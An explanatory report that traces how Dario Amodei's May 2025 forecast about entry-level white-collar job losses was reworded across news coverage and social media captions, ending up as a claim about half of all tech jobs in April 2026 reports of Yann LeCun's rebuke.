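# How April 2026 reports of LeCun's rebuke restated Amodei's job-loss forecast

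## What Amodei forecast in May 2025

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI system Claude. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Yann LeCun is an AI scientist and Turing Award winner. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) describes the award as an annual prize for lasting contributions to computer science. *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion* (Paul and Rooprai, 2026) reports that LeCun joined Meta in 2013 to found its AI research laboratory and left at the end of 2025. In April 2026 LeCun wrote on X that Amodei was wrong and "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market". Business Today quoted the post on 19 April in *‘Dario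 is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026).

Several outlets that reported the rebuke gave the disputed forecast as half of all tech jobs. *Dario Is Wrong*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, for example, presents LeCun as answering remarks about AI "reducing 50% of tech jobs". This report uses "the May 2025 forecast" for what Axios reported that month and "the tech-jobs version" for any wording that applies the 50 percent to all technology jobs. The two claims overlap only for junior technology staff, since the May 2025 forecast also includes workers such as a newly hired paralegal, while the tech-jobs version also includes senior ones such as a software architect with twenty years' experience.

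### One bullet point in Axios

The forecast appeared on 28 May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column in the American news outlet Axios, under the title "A white-collar bloodbath". According to the column's first bullet point, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and make unemployment "spike" to between 10 and 20 percent, within one to five years. Within a year, people restating the forecast had changed each of its five parts: the share, the group, the degree of certainty, the period and the unemployment figure.

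Axios gives the forecast loss as half of entry-level jobs but does not specify how many such jobs there are. No official statistic counts them directly, so a reader cannot look up the total and halve it. Jobs could also be lost without anyone being fired. Later in the article, the Axios writers say they expect companies to stop opening new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and only then replace the people they have. On that account, much of the damage would fall on people who were never hired.

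Amodei's forecast covered jobs that are both white-collar and entry-level. White-collar means office or professional work, such as law, finance, consulting, administration and software. Entry-level means a post for somebody starting a career. The forecast therefore excludes apprentice electricians, whose work is not white-collar, and law partners and senior programmers, whose jobs are not entry-level. The word "all" in "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" extends the claim across industries but not to more senior jobs.

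The word "could" indicates how certain the forecast was, but it is compatible with both a 5 percent and a 60 percent chance, and Axios attached no probability to it. The forecast period, one to five years from 28 May 2025, ends between late May 2026 and late May 2030. When LeCun wrote his post in April 2026, the earliest of those dates was still a month away, so nobody could yet have shown that the forecast had failed by its deadline.

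The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job. Axios joined the job losses and the 10 to 20 percent unemployment figure with "and", which leaves open whether one causes the other. If the job losses cause the unemployment, losing half the jobs in one part of the workforce has to account for the whole rise. If AI causes both separately, some of the unemployment may come from senior staff, or from factories and shops, for which the sentence gives no figures.

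The next bullet point is closer to the tech-jobs version. It warns that jobs could disappear on a large scale in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions, "especially entry-level gigs". It gives no percentage for any of these industries, and "especially" implies that some jobs above entry level are included. A hurried reader could take the figure of half from the previous bullet point and apply it to technology, the first industry listed in this one, though that doesn't mean anyone did. The column also quotes Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, predicting that AI will eviscerate "administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30". He too was talking about entry-level jobs, and he gave no figure. For jobs above entry level, the column reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and others expect companies soon to have no need of mid-level coders.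 That prediction isn't Amodei's, and it has no percentage either.

### Whose words they were

The famous sentence paraphrases Amodei. It ends "Amodei told us" but has no quotation marks around the forecast, so the verbs "wipe out" and "spike" may be his or the reporters'. The column uses "bloodbath" in both its headline and its text but never attributes the word to Amodei. By July 2026, however, Fortune (2026) was writing of Amodei's "repeated warnings of an imminent white-collar bloodbath".

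The words that Axios quoted directly are more alarming in tone and much less specific. "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen," Amodei says. That sentence has no "could", but it also has no number, and the meaning of "this" depends on the sentences the reporters wrote around it. Elsewhere he says that AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming, that the subject is not on people's radar, and that nobody can stop the train but somebody might steer it. Another quotation gives a shorter period than the forecast does, "as little as a couple of years or less", but it refers to when companies will use AI more to do jobs outright than to help people do them.

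Only one quotation gives a figure for joblessness. Amodei imagines a future in which medicine has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, the budget balances, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters introduce this as "one very possible scenario". The figure resembles the top of the range in the paraphrase, and Amodei presumably meant unemployment in the ordinary sense. Taken literally, though, people without jobs include pensioners, students and anyone who has given up looking, and this whole group already makes up well over a fifth of the population in any modern economy. For his exact published words from May 2025, readers have only this scenario, which does not mention the loss of half of jobs, a limit to entry-level work or a period of one to five years.

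Amodei later restated the forecast in writing, with the same share, group and period, so none of this is a reason to doubt that Axios reported him fairly. But an argument that depends on his exact verb can't rely on the paraphrase.

### What other newsrooms did with it

Rewrites began within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025) appeared in Fortune before noon the same day. It gives the period as "within five years", omitting the lower end of the range, and describes the job losses as "a move he said could cause unemployment to spike". Morris thus presents the job losses as a possible cause of higher unemployment and attributes that claim to Amodei, whereas Axios had only joined the two with "and". The article ends with the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, who had called predictions that AI would displace 50 percent of jobs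 by 2027 "uncannily accurate". This second 50 percent figure, a few paragraphs below the first, covers jobs of every kind and has a nearer date.

A day later, the text of SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) was more cautious than Axios. It used "up to half" for the jobs lost, which makes half the maximum, and put "potentially driving" before the unemployment figure. But "set to eliminate" in its headline is much stronger than "could".

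CNN's reporters mostly left out the bottom of Amodei's 10 to 20 percent range for unemployment. In *Why this leading AI CEO is warning*, Duffy credits the forecast to Axios, joins the job losses and unemployment with "and", and gives unemployment of "as much as 20%", which Duffy notes would be about five times the American rate at the time. The omitted 10 percent would have been about two and a half times that rate. Maruf, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, also omits the 10 percent, and at one point describes the job losses as "bringing the unemployment rate to up to 20%", which again makes them the cause of the unemployment.

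The largest change came from the same network on the same day, when CNN (2025) ran a video of its interview under the headline that AI "could wipe out all white collar entry level jobs". This doubles the forecast, but it could easily have been an accident, since deleting "half of" from the Axios sentence leaves almost exactly this headline.

The forecast's share of jobs, time period, certainty and link to unemployment had all changed in under two days. Every version, including the one that was wrong by a factor of two, was still about entry-level white-collar jobs.

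### Amodei on CNN and the BBC

Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei for CNN on the evening of 29 May. Cooper gave the forecast's numbers twice, in the introduction and in his first question, and asked how soon the job losses might happen. Amodei did not repeat the numbers in his answer, according to the transcript (CNN, 2025). He compared AI models from a couple of years earlier to a smart high school student and current ones to a smart college student. He said that he worried "particularly at the entry level", and added that "it's hard to estimate, you know, exactly what the impact would be". He expected people to adapt, though perhaps too slowly.

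Amodei also did not correct Cooper, which is some evidence that Axios had reported him accurately the day before, since he could have disputed the report on air. Later Cooper read out the scenario with the cured cancer and the 20 percent without jobs, and Amodei replied, "that's exactly what I was getting to". They were discussing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Amodei's former boss, who had written that future prosperity would look unimaginable from the present. Amodei agreed about the prosperity but thought Altman was too optimistic about people's ability to adapt. The scenario illustrated his objection because it combined high growth with joblessness.

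The word "could" was important to Amodei's forecast. In the interview, he also said "It's possible" that things would turn out OK, and that if policymakers worried and acted, "then maybe we can prevent it". The forecast was therefore partly conditional, describing what may follow if nobody does much. A low unemployment rate in 2030 might mean that Amodei had misjudged the technology or that governments had listened. That ambiguity is convenient for a forecaster because it makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, as is true of most warnings.

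Maruf reports that Amodei listed the ability to "write computer code" as one of the skills behind entry-level white-collar jobs, alongside summarising a document and turning a pile of sources into a report. Maruf also reports that Amodei had no exact timeline for when these jobs would become obsolete.

CNN's coverage also quotes Amodei in words that differ slightly from the transcript. In the transcript, Amodei explains that he is raising the alarm because others haven't as much, and that "someone needs to say it, you know, to be -- to be clear". Duffy quotes the end of this as "someone needs to say it and to be clear". The added "and" turns a verbal tic into a second thing someone needs to do. The text under CNN's video quotes him as saying "we do need to raise the alarm", where the transcript has "we do need to be raising the alarm". Neither change matters much, and transcripts have errors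 of their own. But a quotation can change within a day, just as a paraphrase can, and readers trust the altered quotation more because they take quotation marks as a guarantee of the exact words.

The BBC interview came out on 4 September 2025 as an episode of Amol Rajan's Radio 4 programme *Radical*, listed as BBC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei named law, consulting, administration and finance as especially exposed, but not technology. His example was document review by junior associates in a law firm, which is "repetitive, but every example is different". Older software tends to fail at such work because it needs the cases to be alike, but Amodei thinks AI is quite good at it. He added that many chief executives privately see AI more as a way to cut headcount than as an aid to their staff.

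Deccan Chronicle's quotations from Amodei are much smoother than his speech in CNN's transcript, so an editor has probably tidied them. The newspaper's headline keeps the forecast's focus on entry-level white-collar jobs, but it says AI will wipe them out "within five years" without giving a share, so a reader could take it to mean all of them. Amodei referred to the same group of jobs in a later interview with Fox News, according to the summary in Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

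### The January 2026 essay

The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* reported that Amodei, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be lost within one to five years. The following week, on 26 January, he published a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI on his own website (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). The essay is the best evidence of how he understands his May 2025 forecast, because it comes directly from him rather than through a reporter.

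In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls predicting in 2025 that AI "could displace half" of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even as it sped up growth and science. He complains that some readers accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Others, he says, "didn't see the 1–5-year time range" and thought he meant that AI was already displacing jobs, which he agrees it probably was not. Amodei was therefore already objecting, three months before the April 2026 reports, that people had missed the time range, one of the forecast's five parts.

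The essay gives the same share, group and period as Axios. But Amodei repeats the period in the present tense ("my prediction … is 1–5 years") without saying whether it still starts in May 2025. If it restarts with the essay, the latest date moves from May 2030 to January 2031, and each further repetition would move it again.

The verb changed more. Axios used "wipe out". In the essay, Amodei uses "displace" when he looks back at 2025, then "disrupted" a few pages later, and writes in a footnote that "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs". Displacing a job is close to eliminating it, but "disrupt" is vaguer because it also covers a junior analyst who keeps the job while all its tasks change. Amodei seems to use the words interchangeably, so a critic who wanted to test the forecast would have to ask him which he meant.

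"Will" in that footnote is also stronger than "could". It would be a mistake to read much into the word, since Amodei warns near the start of the essay that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the footnote without that warning, under the label "Massive job loss". This put "will", his firmest wording, next to "loss", a stronger word than "disrupt" supports. In May 2026 Angelo wrote that Amodei "still says AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work".

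A reader searching the essay for the old unemployment figure could easily be misled, because "10–20%" appears in the section on the economy as a possible annual growth rate of GDP, the total output of a country. Amodei gives no unemployment percentage in the passages on jobs, but he doesn't withdraw the 2025 figure there either. He writes of an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'" and of a short-term shock of unprecedented size.

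In May 2025 Amodei gave the public a number and a warning. The biggest change in the essay is that he explains why he thinks workers will not recover from AI as they did from earlier machines. He begins with farming, where a machine at first does part of the farmer's job and makes the rest more valuable. Even when machines do 90 percent of the work, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent, so wages and perhaps even employment go up. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, in which greater efficiency raises demand instead of reducing it. (In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei used the same idea to support a more hopeful account.) Eventually machines do nearly everything on the farm, and the workers move to factories.

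Amodei expects the last step to fail. Former farmhands could take factory jobs because a threshing machine cannot run a loom. He argues that AI is coming to match people's general cognitive abilities, so it will also be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar abilities. If AI disrupted only one of these fields, its workers could move to the other two and students could change their degree, but disrupting all three at once would leave them no neighbouring field to move to. Amodei concludes that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" rather than a substitute for particular jobs.

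Another reason he gives is that AI improves faster than people can retrain. He also argues that it matches people of lower ability first, so the first people it displaces may be those who find it hardest to change jobs. He adds that developers find a model's weaknesses and train it to overcome them, often within months, whereas the tasks older machines couldn't do left steady work for people.

He also answers objections. He says slow adoption of technology by businesses would only delay the job losses, and physical work may not stay safe for long if AI speeds up the building of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, though he notes that AI already handles a lot of customer service. The economists' best reply is probably comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it is relatively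 good at. Amodei answers that when AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of doing business with a human could outweigh the gain, and that wages might be very low in any case. This answer shows that people might have badly paid work, not that they would have none, and the unemployment rate does not measure pay.

Amodei writes that AI powerful enough to do "most or all jobs, not just entry level" may arrive in much less than five years, but he limits his forecast to half of entry-level jobs over one to five years because companies are slow to adopt it. The entry-level limit therefore describes how far he thinks job losses will have spread by a certain date, not what AI could eventually do. The essay supports 2026 claims that Amodei expected AI to reach well beyond junior staff, but it doesn't support applying the 50 percent figure to any larger group.

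It is also the part of Amodei's case that LeCun most plainly rejects. "There is nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one," LeCun told Axios in a May 2026 interview, Angelo reports. If he is right, displaced office workers will find other work, as the farmhands did, and the exact share matters less. But if AI is a general substitute, the history of farming is a poor guide. The essay mentions LeCun by name in a footnote, but about whether AI systems could ever turn on people, not employment.

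The essay comes closest to a forecast about technology jobs in a passage on how fast AI is improving. Amodei writes that two years earlier AI models could barely finish a line of code, that some people, including engineers at Anthropic, now leave nearly all their coding to AI, and that before long the models "may do the entire task of a software engineer end to end". He gives no percentage of engineers and no date. In a footnote to the quoted sentence, he warns readers against confusing writing code with a software engineer's whole job, because engineers do much more than write code. They also test it, deal with files and installations, and manage cloud computing.

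## The television clip and the caption that circulated in April 2026

Neither Amodei's May 2025 forecast nor his January essay applies the 50 percent figure to technology jobs as a whole. A quotation attributed to him in April 2026 does. It begins "50% of all tech jobs, entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" and predicts that they "will be completely wiped out", with the period given as "within 1–5 years". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Amodei "shared" this in an interview with Fox News, but gives no date for the interview.

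The sentence looks like a caption, the line of text that people on X write above a video. The same article reports that an X user told LeCun he was reacting to "a six-month-old clip". The caption and the clip probably circulated together, and the tech-jobs version probably entered the news with them. This is an inference, since the magazine doesn't say where it found the sentence. Neither the magazine, Business Today nor The Times of India's *Godfather of AI and Meta's most popular ex-employee Yann LeCun* names the X post that LeCun was answering. Blockchain News dates LeCun's post to 18 April. In a reply to another X user two days later, LeCun (2026) wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow pioneer of AI, understands the subject "even less than Dario". That reply contains no percentage and doesn't indicate what LeCun had been watching on the 18th.

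### What Amodei told Fox News

Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, quoted the Fox interview at length on 20 April 2026. In the interview, Amodei said the skills that could help AI cure cancer and Alzheimer's are the same ones it needs to summarise a document or put together a financial report. He said he therefore worries about "entry-level jobs in areas like finance, consulting, tech" and many others, which he thinks "are going to be first augmented, but before long, replaced by AI systems". He added that it is "hard to predict the future", but that there may be "a serious employment crisis". Asked how soon, he said it would not surprise him if "somewhere between one and five years, we started to see big effects".

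Amodei's list includes tech, so the caption's mention of it has some basis. But he was talking about "entry-level jobs" in every field he listed. In the interview, big effects may take one to five years to begin, whereas in the caption the jobs are gone by then. The caption also leaves out the stage in which AI helps junior staff before it replaces them, and it uses "will" to present a worry as a certainty.

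The passages Nairametrics quotes do not include the 50 percent figure. Editorji's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"* (2026) carries a longer text of the same remarks, supplied by the Indian news agency ANI, and it contains no percentage either. Amodei could have given one in a part of the broadcast that neither outlet quoted, or the interviewer could have read out the Axios figures, as Cooper did on CNN. But a reporter who heard him say "half" would probably have included it in a story about job losses.

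The caption omits Amodei's comments on how to respond to the crisis. He told Fox, as he had told CNN, that it "is something we can prevent", though not by halting the technology. He said that six or seven American companies were working on it, that the others would continue if Anthropic stopped, and that if they all stopped, "China would beat us". He proposed teaching people to use AI, measuring its effects on employment and perhaps, eventually, taxing companies like his own.

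Some of the remarks changed even inside quotation marks. *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, an article from the financial site TheStreet that the Miami Herald ran on 20 April, quotes Amodei as telling Fox News that "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems". In ANI's text, he worries that they will be augmented first and replaced afterwards. The article also credits Fox News with the line "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen", which Axios had printed nearly eleven months earlier. Amodei may have said it twice, but more likely the writer confused two sources, since the article switches between Axios and Fox from one paragraph to the next. Two days after LeCun's post, at least one newsroom was already treating the Fox interview and the May 2025 forecast as one current warning.

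### An earlier caption without tech jobs

Ganguly's *50% of all entry-level Lawyers, Consultants, and Finance Professionals*, an article for the Indian site Startuppedia, describes an X post that made a claim similar to the caption's. Damian Player, the head of a company called Agent Integrator, wrote that it was "f***ing insane" that Amodei had said in public what "most C-suites only say behind closed doors". In Player's version, Amodei had said that "50% of all entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" would be "completely wiped out within the next 1–5 years". After this alarming opening, Player gave career advice. He told readers to pick an industry, learn how it works and become its "AI guy", for which they would need Claude but no degree.

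Ganguly's headline is the same sentence without "the next". The caption differs from that headline only in adding "tech jobs," between "all" and "entry-level". The order of the three occupations, the word "completely" and the way the years are written all match. Two people summarizing a television interview separately would hardly choose such similar wording, so one must have copied the other, or both copied somebody else.

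Player's version is probably the older of the two. Ganguly's article has no date, but a copy was online by 15 April 2026, three days before LeCun's post. The caption's earliest known appearance in the press is in the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, which can't be earlier than 18 April because it quotes LeCun's post. An early copy of the page also lists a news digest for 10–16 April, which suggests that the article came out soon afterwards. But these dates are for the articles, and the X posts behind them could have appeared in the opposite order.

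The grammar also supports the view that Player's sentence came before the caption. Player's sentence lists three kinds of people, while the caption lists a kind of job and then three kinds of people, the kind of mismatch that results when someone adds an item to a finished sentence. It is unknown who added the job. That person may have only wanted to interest X's many programmers, or may have remembered that Amodei mentioned tech on Fox.

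Player had already altered the forecast before anyone added tech jobs. It changed Axios's "could" to "will", dropped the unemployment figure, and replaced white-collar jobs in general with three professions, though it kept the limit to entry-level work. The forecast doesn't imply this seemingly smaller claim. Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could go while most trainee lawyers kept theirs, if losses in administration or customer service were heavy enough.

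The sentence also became a quotation. In the body of Ganguly's article, it is part of Player's account of what Amodei said, but the headline puts it in quotation marks and credits it to "Anthropic CEO". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East later printed the longer version as direct speech from a named interview, so readers could not tell that it might be someone else's summary.

### How far "50%" and "entry-level" reach

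The two added words made the sentence ambiguous. If "50% of all" applies to the whole list, the caption predicts the loss of half of tech jobs and half of the lawyers, consultants and finance professionals. If it applies only to "tech jobs", the caption predicts the loss of half of those jobs and all the entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals. The punctuation allows both readings. "Completely wiped out" slightly favours total loss, since it is an odd way to describe the loss of half a profession. Most people will still apply the 50 percent to the whole list, because a number at the start of a list usually covers all of it, and because it is hard to believe that all junior lawyers will disappear within five years.

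"Entry-level" is also ambiguous, since it may describe only the lawyers or the consultants and finance professionals as well. If it describes only the lawyers, and the 50 percent applies only to tech jobs, then the forecast is that every consultant and finance professional will be out of work, including senior partners, which presumably nobody meant.

However a reader answers these two questions, "entry-level" doesn't apply to the tech jobs. In English, an adjective in front of a noun describes that noun and sometimes the nouns that follow, but not an earlier noun on the other side of a comma. A shopping list of "bread, fresh milk and eggs" may call for fresh eggs, but it doesn't specify fresh bread. "Entry-level" could cover the tech jobs only if everything after the comma were an explanation of "tech jobs", and then lawyers would have to be tech workers. As worded, the caption therefore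 means that half of all tech jobs are at risk, at every level of seniority. A reader who knew the forecast could guess that a limit was missing. The Times of India printed the same four fields with "entry-level" at the front, where it applies to all of them.

*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes a long X post from August 2026 in which Amodei argued that social media clips often make his statements sound excessively gloomy in order to get clicks. Ma doesn't report that he singled out any clip, but this caption would have been a fair example. Articles can distort his statements too. In the next paragraph, Ma recalls that Amodei "famously predicted AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs", leaving out "entry-level".

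### Which interview the clip came from

The caption does not match the Fox News remarks closely enough to confirm the magazine's attribution of the clip to Fox. The clip may instead come from an interview with Amodei that Anderson Cooper conducted for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Cooper had also questioned Amodei for CNN in May 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, notes that the CBS interview aired in November 2025, and Quartz reported that it aired on a Sunday evening. A first version of Rogelberg's article appeared on Monday 17 November, so the broadcast was almost certainly on the 16th.

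CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* paraphrases the May 2025 forecast, keeping the figure of half but giving none for unemployment. It quotes Amodei as saying that "without intervention" it is hard to imagine there won't be "some significant job impact there", and that the impact may be broader and faster than with earlier technology. The write-up doesn't make clear whether Amodei said the number himself or accepted it from Cooper, or what "there" refers to. Fortune helps clarify the second point by associating the interview with "entry-level consultants, lawyers, and financial analysts", nearly the same three groups as in Player's caption.

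| Element of the caption | Fox News remarks, as quoted | *60 Minutes* interview, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | absent | "half", in CBS News' paraphrase |
| tech jobs | tech, entry-level only | absent |
| lawyers | absent | entry-level lawyers |
| consultants | consulting, entry-level only | entry-level consultants |
| finance professionals | finance, entry-level only | entry-level financial analysts |
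| "completely wiped out" | "first augmented", then "replaced" | "could wipe out", in CBS News' paraphrase |
| "within 1–5 years" | big effects begin in one to five years | within five years |

The content of the *60 Minutes* interview is a better match except on the tech jobs. Its date also fits the clip's reported age, since the interview was five months old on 18 April 2026 and somebody writing from memory could easily call that six. The occupations are weaker evidence than they look, because Amodei also named law, consulting and finance to the BBC in September 2025 and seems to use them whenever he wants examples.

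The Fox interview is harder to date, but its language suggests a broadcast in late May or June 2025. In ANI's text Amodei says that two years ago AI was "at the level of a smart high school student" and is now probably at that of a smart college student, a comparison he also made on CNN on 29 May 2025. His doubt that anyone can "stop the AI bus" resembles his Axios remark about the train. He also told Fox that the message "hasn't been getting out to ordinary people" or to legislators, which fits the week he began making the forecast better than the autumn, after months of headlines about it. Amodei often repeats himself, so these similarities don't prove the date. Fox News has a page for an interview in which he urges lawmakers to "act now" to prevent job losses, but it gives neither a date nor a programme, and it may be for another appearance, since ANI doesn't quote the phrase. If the estimate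 is right, the Fox footage was ten or eleven months old when LeCun wrote his post, and the user who said six months was off by four or five.

Even so, the clip was probably the Fox interview. The magazine names Fox. Nairametrics and the Miami Herald both reported the Fox remarks as news on 20 April, and neither reported the *60 Minutes* ones, which is hard to explain unless the Fox footage had just resurfaced. The Miami Herald also mentions an attorney, Emily Galvin-Almanza, who had responded to the Fox interview on X by asking where experienced staff would come from in ten years if nobody hired juniors now. Player's post also echoes the Fox remarks. It mentions things that executives say only "behind closed doors" and describes Amodei as "telling ordinary people to wake up". On Fox, Amodei said that chief executives "talk about this in private" and that ordinary people had not heard about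 it. Player might well have written the post after watching the Fox clip, and filled in the number and the professions from what was already widely known about Amodei.

That account would explain why the caption matches neither interview, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The post that LeCun answered, the date of the Fox broadcast and who wrote the words "tech jobs" are still unknown. Without the post, nobody can be certain that the caption appeared above the clip LeCun saw. The evidence that the footage was old is much stronger. Business Today reported that a user had pointed this out to LeCun, and both candidate interviews date from 2025, before Amodei's January essay. The Times of India and Telecomlive's *Why Yann LeCun says Anthropic's Dario Amodei knows nothing* both called the television interview "recent", which was wrong if it was either of those two.

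### The Fox remarks return in May

A month after the quarrel, the Fox interview became news again. On 19 May 2026, ANI reported that Amodei had "warned" of a serious employment crisis, quoting the interview at length without saying when it was broadcast. Editorji published the report unchanged. Open Magazine reworked it into a piece about a "stark warning" that Amodei "has raised". Public TV, an Indian broadcaster, added to ANI's text an X post from the previous day about a different statement, in which Amodei expected very high growth together with unemployment that might exceed 10 percent. A reader of that page would naturally assume that both statements came from the same interview.

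ANI's report doesn't include the 50 percent figure and keeps "entry-level" throughout, so it is far more accurate than the caption in these respects. But it leaves out the date of the quotations, which changes their meaning. A reader who took them as new would think Amodei rated the AI of May 2026 at about the level of a smart college student, when he was probably describing models from a year earlier. That reader would also count one to five years from May 2026 and expect the big effects to begin between 2027 and 2031, a year later than Amodei seems to have meant.

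## How the April 2026 reports worded the forecast

Most reporters who covered LeCun's post summarized the forecast he was objecting to in a single clause. The table compares that clause in four reports with the May 2025 forecast as Axios printed it. The reports are from Business Today, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Telecomlive and the careers website Career Ahead, whose article, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction*, is undated.

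The last two rows, from the same week, mention the forecast but not LeCun. One is the Miami Herald article. The other is MIT's *Business Insider* (2026), a one-sentence notice on a university website about economist Daron Acemoglu's comments on Amodei's warning.

| Report | Share | Group | Certainty | Period | Unemployment figure | Source and date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | half | all entry-level white-collar jobs | "could" | one to five years | 10–20% | its own interview, published 28 May 2025 |
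| Business Today | "up to half"; lower down, "nearly 50%" | "all tech jobs"; lower down, entry-level white-collar jobs | "could" | none; lower down, one to five years | none | "an earlier interview", no outlet or date |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | 50% | "tech jobs"; lower down, the caption's list | no "could"; lower down, "will" | none; lower down, "within 1–5 years" | none | Fox News, no date, though an X user calls the clip six months old |
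| Career Ahead | 50% | "tech jobs" | "could" | none | none | none |
| Telecomlive | none | entry-level white-collar jobs in tech, law, consulting, finance and other sectors | "could" | one to five years | none | "a recent TV interview" |
| Miami Herald | half | all entry-level white-collar jobs | "could" | within five years | 10–20% | Axios, no date |
| MIT | 50% | entry-level office jobs | "will" | none | none | none |

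### A different group

Three of the four reports about LeCun apply the 50 percent figure to tech jobs. This is the most serious change in the table, because Amodei is not known to have made that prediction. A report that only leaves out the period still describes part of his forecast.

Business Today words the forecast in several ways. Its headline mentions only an "AI job loss warning". In the opening sentence, LeCun criticises Amodei for warning that AI could eliminate "up to half of all tech jobs". A subheading reads "50% jobs at risk", without specifying which jobs. Three paragraphs later, the article gives the forecast almost as Axios did, including the limit to entry-level white-collar jobs and the timeframe of one to five years.

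The article doesn't indicate that these are versions of one statement. A reader who noticed the difference could easily conclude that Amodei had made two forecasts, one about technology and one about junior office staff, especially since the article says he has "repeatedly warned" about employment. The share also differs. A loss of 5 percent would be consistent with "up to half", which sets a maximum, but not with "nearly 50%", which is an estimate.

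According to the same passage, Amodei warned of "mass layoffs". Axios had written of the "mass elimination of jobs", beginning with employers leaving positions unfilled. "Mass layoffs" therefore leaves out the graduates who never get hired.

Business Today also quotes the January essay, in which Amodei expects AI capable "enough to do most or all jobs… in much less than 5 years". The ellipsis omits "not just entry level". Those words might have helped a puzzled reader, because they contrast what AI may soon be able to do with the entry-level losses Amodei was forecasting.

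The caption is the more likely source of the word "tech" in the opening sentence. It contains the exact phrase "all tech jobs", which Axios never uses, and LeCun was answering a post on X. The word could also have come from Axios's list of industries. Business Today lists the threatened sectors as "technology, finance and law", which are the first three industries in Axios's second bullet point, in the same order. A writer using that list might have attached the figure of half to the first item.

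Career Ahead probably took the tech-jobs version from another source. Its article covers much of the same material as Business Today's in the same order: LeCun recommends economists, LeCun dismisses Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagrees with Amodei. Both articles move on to Mythos with the words "LeCun's criticism extends beyond". Career Ahead's headline matches one in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, until it breaks off after an opening quotation mark and the word "Destructive". Somebody seems to have reworked Mint's story, Business Today's or a source common to both, and done so carelessly, since the article still calls LeCun the chief AI scientist at Meta, though he left the company at the end of 2025.

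Three outlets printed the tech-jobs version, but perhaps only two reporters chose that wording, and both may have taken it from the same caption.

Career Ahead's headline also credits the forecast to Anthropic instead of Amodei, so readers could mistake the 50 percent for a finding by the company's economists. But in July 2026 Fortune described an analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, based on 18 months of the company's internal economic research, that found no significant impact of AI in the United States. Fortune called this "a markedly different story" from Amodei's. McCrory was describing effects so far, which doesn't contradict a forecast that runs to 2030.

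Telecomlive avoided the error by giving no percentage. It said AI could eliminate "several entry-level white-collar jobs" in tech, law and other fields, presumably meaning several kinds of job. This wording correctly limits the forecast to entry-level white-collar work, though it leaves unclear how many people would be affected. The Times of India also kept "entry-level".

### Certainty, dates and unemployment

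Only one of the four reports, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, dropped the forecast's uncertainty. It referred to Amodei's remarks on "AI reducing 50% of tech jobs", with no "could" or "might", and printed the caption containing "will be completely wiped out". Business Today and Career Ahead both changed the group the forecast applied to but kept "could". Their reporters seem to have picked up a phrase about tech jobs and put it into an otherwise cautious sentence. If they had wanted to make Amodei sound more alarming, "could" would have been the easiest word to change.

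The MIT notice, by contrast, keeps "entry level" but says that half of these office jobs "will be eliminated". This wording is even firmer than "will disrupt" in Amodei's January essay.

None of the April texts in the table gives the date of Amodei's Axios interview. Business Today's "earlier" is correct but vague. Telecomlive and The Times of India both used "recent", which is probably wrong. OfficeChai, an Indian site that covers start-ups, placed the interview in the previous month, though it was nearly eleven months old. Three reports of the rebuke therefore appear to misdate the interview, and one of them is in the table.

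A reader who trusted OfficeChai's date would expect the five years to end in about March 2031, not May 2030. The wrong date also makes it harder to follow Amodei's views, because the emphasis of his public statements kept changing. According to Fortune, he had "moderated somewhat" by May 2026, weeks after the quarrel. In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. A reader who thought the television remarks dated from April 2026 would conclude that he had softened his view within a month, when he had made the remarks the previous year.

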